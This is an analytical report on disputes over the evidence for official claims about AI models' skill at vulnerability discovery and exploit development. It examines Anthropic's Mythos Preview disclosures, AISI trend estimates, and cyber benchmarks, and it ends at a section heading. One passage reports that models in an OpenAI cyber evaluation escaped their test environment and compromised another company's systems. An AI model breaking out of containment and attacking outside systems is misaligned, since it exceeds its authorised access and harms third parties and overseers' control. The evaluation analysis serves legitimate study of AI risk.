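# Outside critiques of the evidence for official claims about AI and exploit development

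## What official claims about AI and exploit development say

Governments and AI developers publish findings on how much AI models help people turn software flaws into working attacks. This report calls a finding an official claim if it comes from a public body or from the company that built the model. Some official claims are warnings that a model is dangerous, and others are reassurances that it falls short of a danger level. Outsiders have disputed both kinds, usually because they doubt that the published evidence supports the conclusion. Understanding these disputes requires a few terms from computer security.

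### Finding a flaw and using it

MITRE's *CWE-1284*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, contains example code for a shop that multiplies a price of 20.00 by whatever quantity the customer enters and charges the customer the total. The code never checks that the quantity is positive, so a customer who orders minus three items is billed minus 60, and the shop credits that amount to the customer's account. The missing check is a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software that someone can use to make it do something its owner did not authorise. The order for minus three items is an *exploit*, the code or input that uses the vulnerability.

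If the firm that makes the shop software does not know about the missing check, the flaw is also a *zero-day*, and no patch for it exists. Official definitions differ slightly. The *zero day attack* glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) requires a "previously unknown" vulnerability. The glossary in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in May 2025, requires only that no security fix be available. A flaw the maker knows about but has not fixed fits the British definition better than the American one. Once the maker issues a fix, the vulnerability becomes a known one, and attackers have to look for systems whose owners have not updated. A warning about AI and known vulnerabilities therefore mostly concerns those who are slow to patch, while a warning about zero-days concerns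 everyone who runs the software.

*Vulnerability discovery* means finding a flaw, and *exploit development* means turning a known flaw into a working exploit. Exploiting the flaw in the shop example takes one keystroke, but exploit development can be much harder elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a research institute's review of the public evidence on one family of models, uses the example of a buffer overflow, a mistake that lets data spill past the memory meant for it. An attacker who has found the overflow still needs an input that corrupts the memory in exactly the right way. The result may be a crash, or the attacker may be able to run any code they like.

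Evidence about AI's skill at discovering vulnerabilities is weak evidence about its skill at developing exploits, and vice versa. Epoch AI judged that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to partner organisations in April 2026, was a large advance in exploit development, but could not tell how large an advance it was in discovery. A few months earlier, by contrast, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described the evidence of meaningful AI assistance as particularly strong for discovery. It cited a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which one system found 77% of the vulnerabilities the organisers had planted.

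Official statements still often combine vulnerability discovery and exploit development. The NCSC uses a single abbreviation, VRED, for "vulnerability research and exploit development", and expects the most significant AI cyber development to come from it. NCSC New Zealand's *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026) opens with AI models' demonstrated ability to discover vulnerabilities, and its next sentence moves on to malicious actors exploiting those flaws faster and at greater scale. Combining the skills is reasonable because an attacker needs both. A model that writes good exploits can also use them to check whether a suspected flaw is real, which Epoch AI suggests partly explains Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms. But when a warning says "discover and exploit", readers cannot tell which skill was tested. Tests can separate the two. Some give the model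 a description of the flaw, so it only has to develop the exploit. OpenAI's version of CVE-Bench withholds both the description and the source code, so the model has to find the flaw as well.

### Capability and uplift

*Uplift* is the difference AI makes to what a given person can achieve. For a named actor and a named task:

uplift = success rate with AI − success rate with the baseline

The *baseline* is whatever the person would have used otherwise, which might be no AI, a search engine and ordinary tools, or an earlier model. Suppose 30 of 100 novices complete a hacking exercise with an AI model, and 20 of 100 similar novices complete it with a search engine. The model's uplift over a search engine is ten percentage points for novices on that exercise. Professionals who succeed 95 times in 100 either way get no uplift from it.

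That zero can be misleading because success rates don't measure speed. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "capability uplift", which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which increases the scale and speed of attacks. The professionals in the example might attack ten times as many targets even if their success rate did not rise. To detect this, a study has to apply the same subtraction to time or cost.

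A test in which a model works alone measures capability. Measuring uplift requires comparing people's success rates with and without the model. The model's success rate alone may also differ from that of a person using it. The person may do better than the model alone by correcting a mistake that any human would notice, or worse by failing to follow its advice. And a model that solves most of a test by itself gives no uplift on that test to someone who already has a ready-made exploit for every flaw in it.

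Two RAND studies show how far measurements of capability and uplift can diverge. Both used the same capture-the-flag challenges, which are self-contained hacking exercises that end when the player retrieves a hidden string. In a randomised trial, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, found mostly insignificant uplift from the chatbots of 2025. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the challenges to an AI agent, a model that runs commands itself. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than US$20 in total, on prompts that contained no meaningful cyber knowledge. It ran on newer models, so the contrast does not isolate the effect of letting AI work alone. The contrast does show that capability starts to stand in for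 uplift when launching an agent takes no skill, because the agent's success rate is then close to a novice's success rate with AI. Measuring uplift still requires the novice's success rate without AI, which Sperisen and colleagues had only because the earlier trial had recorded how people did on the same challenges.

Carter Musheno, an intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, makes the point more generally in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. He pictures an attacker on a ladder below a gate. The rungs are the money, expertise and tools the attacker already has, and a model matters to the extent that it supplies missing rungs. He says an evaluation should name the actor and the harmful outcome, identify the bottleneck that the model weakens, state what human work remains, and ask whether the same skill helps defenders.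 He also wants testers to compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without the model. Few official claims about exploits include this much detail.

### Who makes the claims and who disputes them

Developers make most of their claims in *system cards*, the reports that describe a model's tests and risks at release. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, which Epoch AI quotes, Anthropic describes the model as "far ahead" of Claude Opus 4.8 on skills such as exploit development and "only modestly above" Mythos Preview. This comparison ranks the models but doesn't estimate what any attacker gains.

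The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested leading models since November 2023, also makes claims about models acting alone. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says performance in some areas is doubling every eight months, and its *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* says current models can "autonomously execute increasingly complex attack chains".

National cyber agencies publish forecasts, and they write more about attackers than about models. The NCSC combines classified intelligence, which outsiders cannot check, with industry, academic and open sources. It expresses its judgements on a fixed scale of probability words. Developers also withhold evidence, sometimes because they think publishing true information could cause harm, which is called an *information hazard*. The US government also makes claims about AI and cyberattacks. NIST publishes guidance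 on managing the misuse risk of AI models, and Musheno cites this guidance as a precedent for measuring what a model adds to existing tools.

The critics include security researchers, some of whom maintain software that the models have searched for flaws. Governance analysts such as Musheno ask what a test result implies for policy, and other groups grade AI companies on their safety reports. Official and outside work sometimes overlap. AISI commissioned the RAND trial. AISI staff also served in the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*, though its independent writers had full discretion over the content.

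### From a test result to a public claim

Six steps separate a model's output in a laboratory from a sentence in a press release: the task, the elicitation, the score, the comparison, the inference to real attacks, and the wording. One AISI estimate involves all six. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 the institute estimated that the "80%-reliability cyber time horizon" of leading models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, "given a 2.5M token limit". A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete by itself at the stated success rate, measured by the time a human expert would need. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

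The first objection is that the *task* testers set is narrower than a real attack. AISI's tests include only some of the capabilities that a real attack would require, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. Bengio and colleagues say the same of most evaluations, and add that results on tests where a model reads the source code do not reliably transfer to targets whose code the attacker cannot see. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that testers focus heavily on exploitation and give little attention to reconnaissance and evading defences.

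*Elicitation* covers the tools, prompts, attempts and computing budget that testers use to bring out what a model can do. Critics can object that the testers did not try hard enough or that they gave the model help no attacker would have. The 2.5-million-token limit keeps results comparable across models, but it may also hide what a model could do with more tokens. AISI has allowed 100 million tokens on its *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks where an attack requires several steps.

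Another objection is that the counting rule produced the score. AISI uses a strict rule, under which a model must succeed 80% of the time. OpenAI uses a looser one for capture-the-flag tasks in its system cards. It runs 16 attempts at each task and reports pass@12, which credits the model if at least one attempt in twelve works. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that solves a task one time in five therefore scores 20% on a single attempt and about 93% on twelve. Both figures are correct, but the second is more relevant to an attacker who can retry easily and undetected, while the first is more relevant if a failed attempt would expose the attacker.

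A score means little without a comparison, and critics often find that the comparison is missing or is the wrong one. AISI compares models with the working time of human experts, and compares its new trend with its own November 2025 estimate of eight months. Neither comparison shows what a person could do without the model. Comparisons between models can also mislead. On a *saturated benchmark*, where the best models score too near the maximum for the test to separate them, a better model looks equal to a worse one. Critics can be misled too. Epoch AI found that some who rated GPT-5.5 level with Mythos Preview were relying on tests of an early internal version of Mythos Preview.

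The *inference to real attacks* is the longest step. Sperisen and colleagues point out that capture-the-flag tasks and many cyber ranges contain passive targets, with no defender to notice the intruder and respond. Evidence from actual incidents is also hard to interpret, because a rise in recorded attacks may reflect AI assistance or just better detection, as Bengio and colleagues observe. But the broad objection that skills shown in tests do not carry over to real systems is now much weaker. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their test environment and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, using a previously unknown vulnerability in the process. The narrower objection remains that a test score does not predict how many attacks will occur or how severe they will be. The incident also does not show how much the models would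 help a particular criminal, because they acted alone.

Finally, qualifications tend to get dropped when official claims are reworded. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned in May 2026 about the use of AI tools "by sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals". In the headline of *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*, The Record wrote that AI is speeding up the discovery of flaws but didn't mention the skilled individuals. Governments also drop qualifications from their own findings. AISI concedes that time horizons are "inexact predictors of performance", while the UK government advertises "hard numbers" in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a press release about the institute's trends report. The numbers may well be reliable for the tasks that AISI ran, but they are a much less reliable measure of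 danger to the public.

### Claims of danger and claims of safety

Developers often state their conclusions relative to a *threshold*, the level of capability at which the company's *safety framework* requires stronger protection. A safety framework is the company's policy on which capabilities require which precautions. OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels are examples of thresholds. Showing that a model is above a threshold takes different evidence from showing that it is below. One genuine success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure shows only that it did not do the task with those tools, prompts and budget.

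The same defect in a test can therefore strengthen one claim and weaken the other. A tight token limit makes a warning more convincing, because the model succeeded despite it, but makes a reassurance less convincing. A network without defenders has the opposite effect. Success there proves less about real attacks, while failure is quite informative because the model could not beat even an undefended target.

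Developers make a third kind of claim, that they cannot rule out danger. Bengio and colleagues write that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because of biological and chemical risks, although testing had found no definitive evidence that the model had reached the relevant threshold. Neither such a decision nor the lack of definitive evidence proves whether a model is dangerous or safe.

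Critics have challenged both warnings and reassurances. Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating what Mythos Preview could do. By contrast, Bengio and colleagues write that third parties have reportedly drawn greater cyber capabilities out of some models than pre-release testing had measured, by building better software around them.

Reassurances also go out of date. The NCSC judged in May 2025 that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027, a forecast that is hard to reconcile with what happened at Hugging Face. The RAND trial became outdated even faster. It ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and was published on May 28. Evidence that Sperisen and colleagues published four weeks later indicates that, by May 28, anyone able to install a commercial coding agent could solve the challenges that had defeated nearly all of the trial's participants.

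## Showcase exploits whose details are withheld

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, it gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could fix flaws in widely used software before other companies built models as capable. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), said the model had found "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities" and that all the major browsers and operating systems were affected. Outsiders could not check most of this because the flaws were unpatched and Anthropic was withholding the details.

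### What Anthropic published in April

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave the technical evidence on the same day in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They wrote that over 99% of the vulnerabilities they had found were still unpatched, so they described only a few, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video. For a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, the model also wrote an exploit that gives an attacker on the internet complete control of a server. They say no human helped after the initial request. They withheld the model's browser exploits and most of its operating-system exploits.

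Some of the published cases are less alarming than the announcement. The OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash a machine but not take it over. Anthropic concedes that the FFmpeg flaw is not critical and would be hard to exploit. It also reports that the model found many remotely triggerable flaws in the Linux kernel but could not exploit any of them after several thousand scans. Citing this failure, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* wrongly told readers that the model had been unable to exploit any of its Linux findings. Anthropic's post also reports nearly a dozen exploits that turn an ordinary account on a Linux machine into full control of it.

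The best published evidence on exploit development is a test in which Anthropic gave two models the same flaws in the Firefox browser, all of which Mozilla had already patched. Claude Opus 4.6, the earlier model, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 and got part of the way 29 more times. The test left out Firefox's sandbox, which confines an attacker who has broken into one part of the browser, so these exploits would not have taken over a real user's computer. But both models had the same advantage, so the gap between them is informative. Anthropic's post also offers an anecdote about uplift, which is much weaker evidence. Anthropic engineers with no security training reportedly asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning, but Anthropic doesn't say how many engineers tried or how often the model failed.

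Anthropic published 15 cryptographic commitments so that outsiders can check the withheld cases later. Each is a hash, a short string computed from a document. Nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the document, or produce a different document with the same string. When Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company already had that exact text on April 7. Until then the hash proves very little, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the files could be empty. They promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maker. Even if all 15 are confirmed, they will verify only the showcase, not the claim about thousands.

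### The 198 reviews

Anthropic based its claim of thousands of vulnerabilities on a sample. Security contractors manually reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. In 98%, their rating was within one level of the model's on a scale of low, medium, high and critical. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if the remaining findings held up equally well, there would be over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity. Tom's Hardware objected in its headline that the claims "rely on just 198 manual reviews".

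The number 198 is not the problem. For a random sample, the standard error of the agreement rate is

√(0.89 × 0.11 / 198) ≈ 0.022

which gives a 95% margin of about 4.4 percentage points either way. The true agreement rate would then lie between roughly 85% and 93%, whether the model had found two thousand flaws or twenty thousand. Opinion polls rely on the same arithmetic. A sampling error of this size could not turn thousands of severe flaws into a few hundred.

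The calculation works only if Anthropic chose the 198 at random, and it probably did not. Carlini and colleagues say they sent the highest-severity findings to the reviewers, but do not explain how they chose these 198. Suppose 1,000 of 5,000 findings come with a clean, repeatable crash, and reviewers agree with the model on 89% of those but only 40% of the rest. A sample drawn only from the findings with crashes would show about 89% agreement, however large it was, while the figure for all 5,000 would be about 50%.

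Data that Anthropic released six weeks later suggest that the selection mattered. In a May 22 progress report, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that reviewers, nearly all from outside firms, had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical in open-source software, whose code anyone can read. The reviewers judged 90.6% of the findings to be real flaws but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical. If the April sample consisted of findings that the model had rated high or critical, as the phrase "highest severity" implies, then at least 89% had kept a high or critical rating. Chance cannot explain a fall from 89% to 62% in samples this large, and excluding the false findings raises the May figure only to 69%. Either the 198 findings in the April sample were unrepresentative of later ones, or the reviewers became stricter.

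The claim about thousands still holds at the lower rate. The model had rated 6,202 open-source findings high or critical by May 22, and 62.4% of that is nearly 3,900. Reviewers had already confirmed 1,094 of them individually. The projection of over a thousand critical flaws has less support so far. Anthropic (2026) now publishes a comparison of the model's ratings with the outside firms' ratings, covering 1,868 findings as of November 2. Overall agreement is 88%, almost the same as in April. But the model rated 302 findings critical, and the firms agreed on only 170 of them, or 56%, and lowered most of the others to high. The firms also raised a few findings to critical, for a total of 189. Most of the model's findings still await review, so the final number could be much higher.

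The November comparison also uses a selected sample. It covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report to a maintainer, which excludes most of those that reviewers rejected. In this sample, 96% of the model's high and critical ratings stay high or critical, compared with 62% in May.

Maintainers, the people who look after the software, rate fewer findings as severe than the firms do. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that among findings rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Anthropic replies that maintainers often apply project-specific rules that the model has no access to. That explains the gap, but it doesn't make the model's rating the better guide to danger, because a maintainer usually knows whether anyone can reach the faulty code in practice. But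 maintainers have an interest in giving low ratings to flaws in their own software, and they have rated few of the findings. Even if they would downgrade half of the 6,202, about 3,100 severe flaws would remain.

### What has come out since

Complaints about missing details began before Mythos Preview. In February Anthropic said it had found more than 500 vulnerabilities with an earlier model. Malcolm (2026) pointed out in *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*, a post to a security mailing list, that the company had listed three of them. None of the three appeared to have a CVE number, the standard identifier for publicly recorded vulnerabilities. About a week after the April launch, the security company VulnCheck searched the CVE records and found 40 credited to Anthropic researchers, one of which explicitly mentioned Glasswing.

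Anthropic opened a public dashboard on May 22. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) relayed the first figures to the same mailing list, which were that the company had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects. The dashboard includes a ledger with a hash for each finding, and Anthropic reveals the finding when its disclosure period ends. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) said there was "something fishy" about the data and called the refusal to release details a big problem. A day later, *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) noted that the ledger showed only 27 fixed findings and did not include the FreeBSD flaw from the April showcase. Ten findings had already passed the 90-day limit in Anthropic's policy without being revealed.

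The record is now much larger. By November 2, Anthropic had counted 37,966 candidate findings, 5,087 reports to maintainers in 680 projects, and 629 patches. The dashboard lists about 95 public CVE records. They include the FreeBSD flaw, as well as flaws in Linux and FreeBSD that let an ordinary user take over the machine, and a critical flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL that lets an attacker forge certificates for any website. An entry for Firecracker, a program for running virtual machines, fits the description of a flaw that Carlini and colleagues left unnamed in April, though Anthropic does not say it is the same one.

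These entries confirm part of the April claim, that Claude models found serious flaws in some of the most heavily examined software in the world. But the dashboard covers only open-source software, so it cannot confirm anything about Windows or most of macOS. The only browser-related flaw in the public entries is in NSS, an encryption library that Firefox uses, so the browser exploits, which were the most impressive part of the announcement, are still unverified in this record. Readers also cannot tell from the dashboard how many of the 15 April commitments Anthropic has honoured. In July the April post still listed all 15 as hashes. The dashboard does not link its entries to those hashes and uses a different hashing format, so nobody can match the two lists without the original documents.

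The headline count of 5,087 vulnerabilities includes 3,225 that Anthropic reported directly to maintainers without outside review, in some cases because the maintainers asked for this. Anthropic warns that these reports may contain false positives. In April it had described contractors manually validating every report before it was sent. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* still promises human review, with the qualifier "generally". Anthropic gives a true-positive rate of 94.2% for the findings that outside firms reviewed, but this rate counts a finding as a true positive even if someone had already reported the flaw or the maintainer sees no reason to fix it.

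Garrity doubted an earlier version of this rate, 91.4%, because the ledger contained more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones. The inference is weak because a withdrawn entry is not necessarily false. Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details and has to issue a new hash, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). But Garrity was right to suspect that the counts were unreliable. In November Anthropic lowered three of its totals after discovering that many of its reported findings were duplicates of each other.

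Schneier found it strange that maintainers had patched so few of the flaws. As of May, they had patched 75 of the 530 high or critical ones that Anthropic had reported. Anthropic gave three reasons: the 90-day period had barely begun, its count missed some patches that maintainers had released without an announcement, and maintainers were overloaded. The November figures make the first reason less important. Even if all 629 patches had gone to the 1,596 flaws reported by May 22, more than half of those flaws would still be open after five months, unless a great many were duplicates. Overload is a plausible explanation, since some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, but many of the unreviewed reports may also have been wrong, and the patch count is consistent with both explanations.

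### Could other models have found the same flaws?

Finding real flaws doesn't necessarily show a leap in capability, because an older or cheaper model might have found them too. The security start-up AISLE tested small models on the flaws Anthropic had showcased. According to Epoch AI, AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of them.

Recognising a flaw in the relevant code is much easier than finding it in a whole program. For example, a model might flag a flawed file 90% of the time but also flag 5% of clean files. If testers show it only the flawed file, it scores 90%. If they run it on a whole program of 1,000 files, one of them flawed, it also raises about 50 false alarms, and someone has to investigate every flagged file.

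AISLE's result still has some value, because Anthropic narrowed the search as well. Anthropic's software had Claude rank the files in each program by how likely they were to contain a flaw, then assigned one file to each copy of the model. A small model could go through the files in the same way at low cost. The usefulness of its results would depend on how often it raised false alarms on clean code, which a test on flawed code cannot measure. *Benchmarking Opus 4.6 For Vuln Detection* (2026), by ZeroPath, gives a reason to doubt that the results would be usable. ZeroPath, which sells security tools, tested Opus 4.6 on 435 C functions known to be vulnerable. With good prompts and tools, the model found at most a quarter of the flaws, produced many false positives, and gave different results from run to run. If a leading model from early 2026 missed most flaws even when shown the vulnerable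 functions, the showcased flaws may be unusually easy to recognise.

A case in which Anthropic had not yet pointed anyone to the code offers better support for AISLE's position. According to Garrity, AISLE found a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported the same flaw. This shows that others could find at least one of the flaws on Anthropic's list, but not how many more they could find.

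The FreeBSD exploit has prompted a similar dispute. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, a critic's blog post, claims that Opus 4.6 can reproduce the exploit in four hours. Carlini and colleagues had already acknowledged that another company got Opus 4.6 to exploit the flaw, but said that it needed human guidance and Mythos Preview did not. Opus 4.6 also had a public advisory to start from, which Mythos Preview did not. The exploit is therefore poor evidence of a large gain in technical skill, though it may be evidence of a gain in autonomy. The Firefox comparison, in which Opus 4.6 succeeded twice and Mythos Preview 181 times, is much harder to dismiss.

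The most disappointing result came from curl, a data transfer library that is one of the most heavily audited programs. Its maintainers had reportedly already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview produced five findings, which Epoch AI counts as one low-severity vulnerability and four false positives. Garrity describes one of those four as a real bug with no effect on security. Daniel Stenberg, the lead maintainer, saw no evidence that the model found more problems, or more advanced ones, than earlier tools had.

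Five findings are a tiny sample, but they show that Anthropic's average success rate does not apply everywhere. If 90.6% of the findings in curl had been real, the chance that two or fewer of the five were real would be less than one in 100. The rate was probably lower in curl because others had already removed most of its flaws, so a larger share of what any tool flags there will be false, as in the 1,000-file example. Epoch AI takes the curl result as a sign that earlier models were already very good at discovery, since they seem to have found what Mythos Preview would have found. Another possibility is that curl had almost nothing left for any model to find, in which case the result is weak evidence about which model is better.

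The organisations that Anthropic invited into Glasswing were much more positive. Anthropic reports that Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its systems, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the false-positive rate better than that of human testers. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in Firefox 148. According to Epoch AI, Mozilla also said that the model was as good as elite researchers but had found no new kinds of flaw. Cloudflare and the security company Palo Alto Networks noted that Mythos Preview could combine several minor bugs into a serious exploit. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview*, written after more than 500 hours of testing, is more reserved. It says that the model strengthens a good security programme if experts supervise it, but cannot run one.

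These reports carry weight because the companies examined their own code and did not have to rely on Anthropic's description of it. Most of the companies received the model through a project they had publicly joined as partners, which may have made their reports more favorable. A bigger weakness is that the companies rarely say how hard they searched. Mozilla's comparison with Opus 4.6 comes closest to what the critics want, but it involves two different versions of Firefox, and the tenfold increase would mean less if Mozilla had also spent ten times as much on the second search.

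### More flaws or more searching

Epoch AI faced the same difficulty on a larger scale. It counted the high and critical vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations recorded each month. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI expects these figures to rise further, because vulnerabilities often enter the public record some time after their discovery. The timing suggests that Mythos Preview caused the increase.

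But the number of flaws that people find depends on how much they search as well as on how good their tools are:

flaws found = amount of searching × flaws found per unit of searching

The 21 organisations could have produced the same rise by searching 3.6 times as much in May, with tools no better than before. Funding was available for that much searching. Carlini and colleagues spent under $20,000 on a thousand runs against OpenBSD, which produced the showcased flaw and several dozen other findings. At that price, $100 million in credits would pay for 5,000 such campaigns. The credits are a ceiling for the whole project, so participants had presumably used only some of them by May, but OpenAI was funding a similar effort at the same time. Epoch AI therefore does not treat the spike as proof that Mythos Preview is much better at discovery.

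Separating the two causes would require running an old model and a new one on the same code with the same budget. Carlini and colleagues report one test that comes close. They ran each model once on roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash it could cause on a scale from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each reached level 1 between 150 and 175 times and level 2 about 100 times. Mythos Preview had 595 crashes at those two levels, between two and four times as many, depending on whether the earlier models' level 1 counts include their level 2 crashes. Mythos Preview reached level 5, which means complete control of the program, ten times, and the earlier models never did.

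The test is imperfect because Anthropic ran it privately and one run of Mythos Preview may cost more than one run of Opus 4.6. Still, it suggests a dramatic improvement in exploiting flaws and a moderate one in finding them, which Epoch AI left as an open question.

### What secrecy protects

Anthropic says it withholds these details to avoid an information hazard. Carlini and colleagues say it would be irresponsible to describe unpatched flaws, and they admit that withholding the descriptions makes some of their claims difficult to verify. The argument for withholding is strong when a flaw is unpatched, because a published description would spare attackers the work of finding the flaw while users have no fix to install. The argument is even stronger if the claims about Mythos Preview are true, because a model that can quickly turn a description into an exploit makes every description more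 dangerous.

This protection is temporary because other people find the same flaws. Garrity counted 18 findings in the ledger that had patches before Anthropic reported them. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that models at the level of Mythos Preview would be widely available within six to twelve months. An attacker with such a model would not need Anthropic's description. Secrecy therefore gives maintainers time, which is useful only if they hear about the flaw and fix it. The 135-day limit starts when Anthropic reports a flaw, so it doesn't yet apply to unreported ones. By November there were nearly 33,000 candidates that no maintainer had received. Many will turn out to be false or duplicates, but the real ones can stay secret indefinitely under this rule.

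Secrecy is harder to justify after a patch is released. Anthropic's policy generally allows it to wait 45 days before publishing full technical details, so that users can update. (Garrity noticed that another passage in the policy commits Anthropic to sharing details after 90 days or when a patch is released, whichever comes first.) But a patch already shows attackers what was wrong. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. One of the harder ones took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Waiting 45 days therefore offers users little protection from attackers who have such a model, though it still protects them from other attackers.

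Most of what the critics in this section asked for would not help an attacker. They wanted to know how many runs produced the findings, what the runs cost, how many findings were false, and how earlier models did on the same code. Totals across hundreds of projects do not reveal where any flaw is, although a count for a single small project might attract unwelcome attention. Anthropic has published much of this. It gave costs for OpenBSD and FFmpeg in April and has given false-positive rates since May. It has not published the cost of the whole open-source search, how it chose the 198 reports, or the results of running Opus 4.6 over the same projects on the same budget. None of these is an information hazard, and the last would do much to answer Epoch AI's question about discovery.

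Tests on old flaws are another safe option. Cheng and colleagues ran Mythos Preview and earlier Claude models on flaws that already had patches, so there was little left to hide. But a model may have read about an old flaw during training. Carlini and colleagues found that in a few cases Mythos Preview referred to published instructions for the flaw it was supposed to exploit. They had turned to zero-days because nobody could have written about them yet. The remaining option for zero-days is to let someone inspect the evidence in private. Six outside firms already examine unpatched findings, but Anthropic hires them and decides which findings they see. An inspector whom Anthropic did not pay could draw a random sample from all 37,966 candidates and publish only the percentages.

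## Benchmarks and simulated networks

A benchmark tests every model on the same tasks under the same rules, a comparison that Anthropic's showcase mostly lacked. Outsiders can also rerun an open benchmark. But a benchmark's designers must decide what counts as success, how long a model gets and which defences to switch on. Much of the argument over Mythos Preview came from people comparing scores based on different decisions.

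### How a benchmark produces a score

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, in the Linux kernel and in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. For each one, a model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The model has one attempt of up to two hours to turn these into an exploit that runs unauthorized code. The testers hide a random string where only such code can reach it, and the model has to submit the string. Mythos Preview submitted the right string in 226 tasks and GPT-5.5 in 210.

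The published scores are lower because an AI judge read the record of each success and disqualified it if the model had exploited a flaw other than the assigned one. That left 157 successes for Mythos Preview and 120 for GPT-5.5, or 17.5% and 13.4% of the tasks. Mythos Preview's lead grew from 8%, when every captured string counted, to 31%. The stricter rule is the better measure of exploit development, since the task was to exploit a particular flaw. But the larger counts also matter to a company worried about break-ins, because an attacker can use any flaw that works.

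Anthropic helped run the Mythos Preview tests, and only a Claude model judged them. The resulting bias is probably small. Wang and colleagues compared Claude's verdicts on 58 successes with human verdicts and found that Claude made two mistakes, both times by being too lenient.

### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, into a single index. Such an index is usually built by assuming that a model's score on each test follows an S-shaped curve as its ability rises, then finding the abilities that best fit all the scores. Epoch AI drew a straight trend line through the index from early 2025 onwards. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the line (90% interval 3 to 13), so models on the old trend would have taken about 7 more months to reach its level. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (interval 1 to 5).

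The two intervals overlap, but this is weaker evidence of a tie than it seems, because Epoch AI measured both models against the same line. An error in the line would shift both estimates in the same direction and leave most of the gap between them.

The scores that make up the index are a bigger concern. Many come from developers' own system cards, and Epoch AI read others off published charts. Most of the tests score a single attempt, but OpenAI counts a simulated network as solved if the model succeeds once in sixteen attempts. Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from large jumps on four tests. One is Anthropic's own SCONE-Bench, which contains 405 smart contracts (programs that hold money on the Ethereum blockchain) that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. Mythos Preview exploited every one that Anthropic tested, but some of those attacks were probably described online before the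 model was trained, so memory may have helped. The seven-month figure is a fair summary of the public scores, but those scores are not fully independent of the developers.

### Two versions of one model

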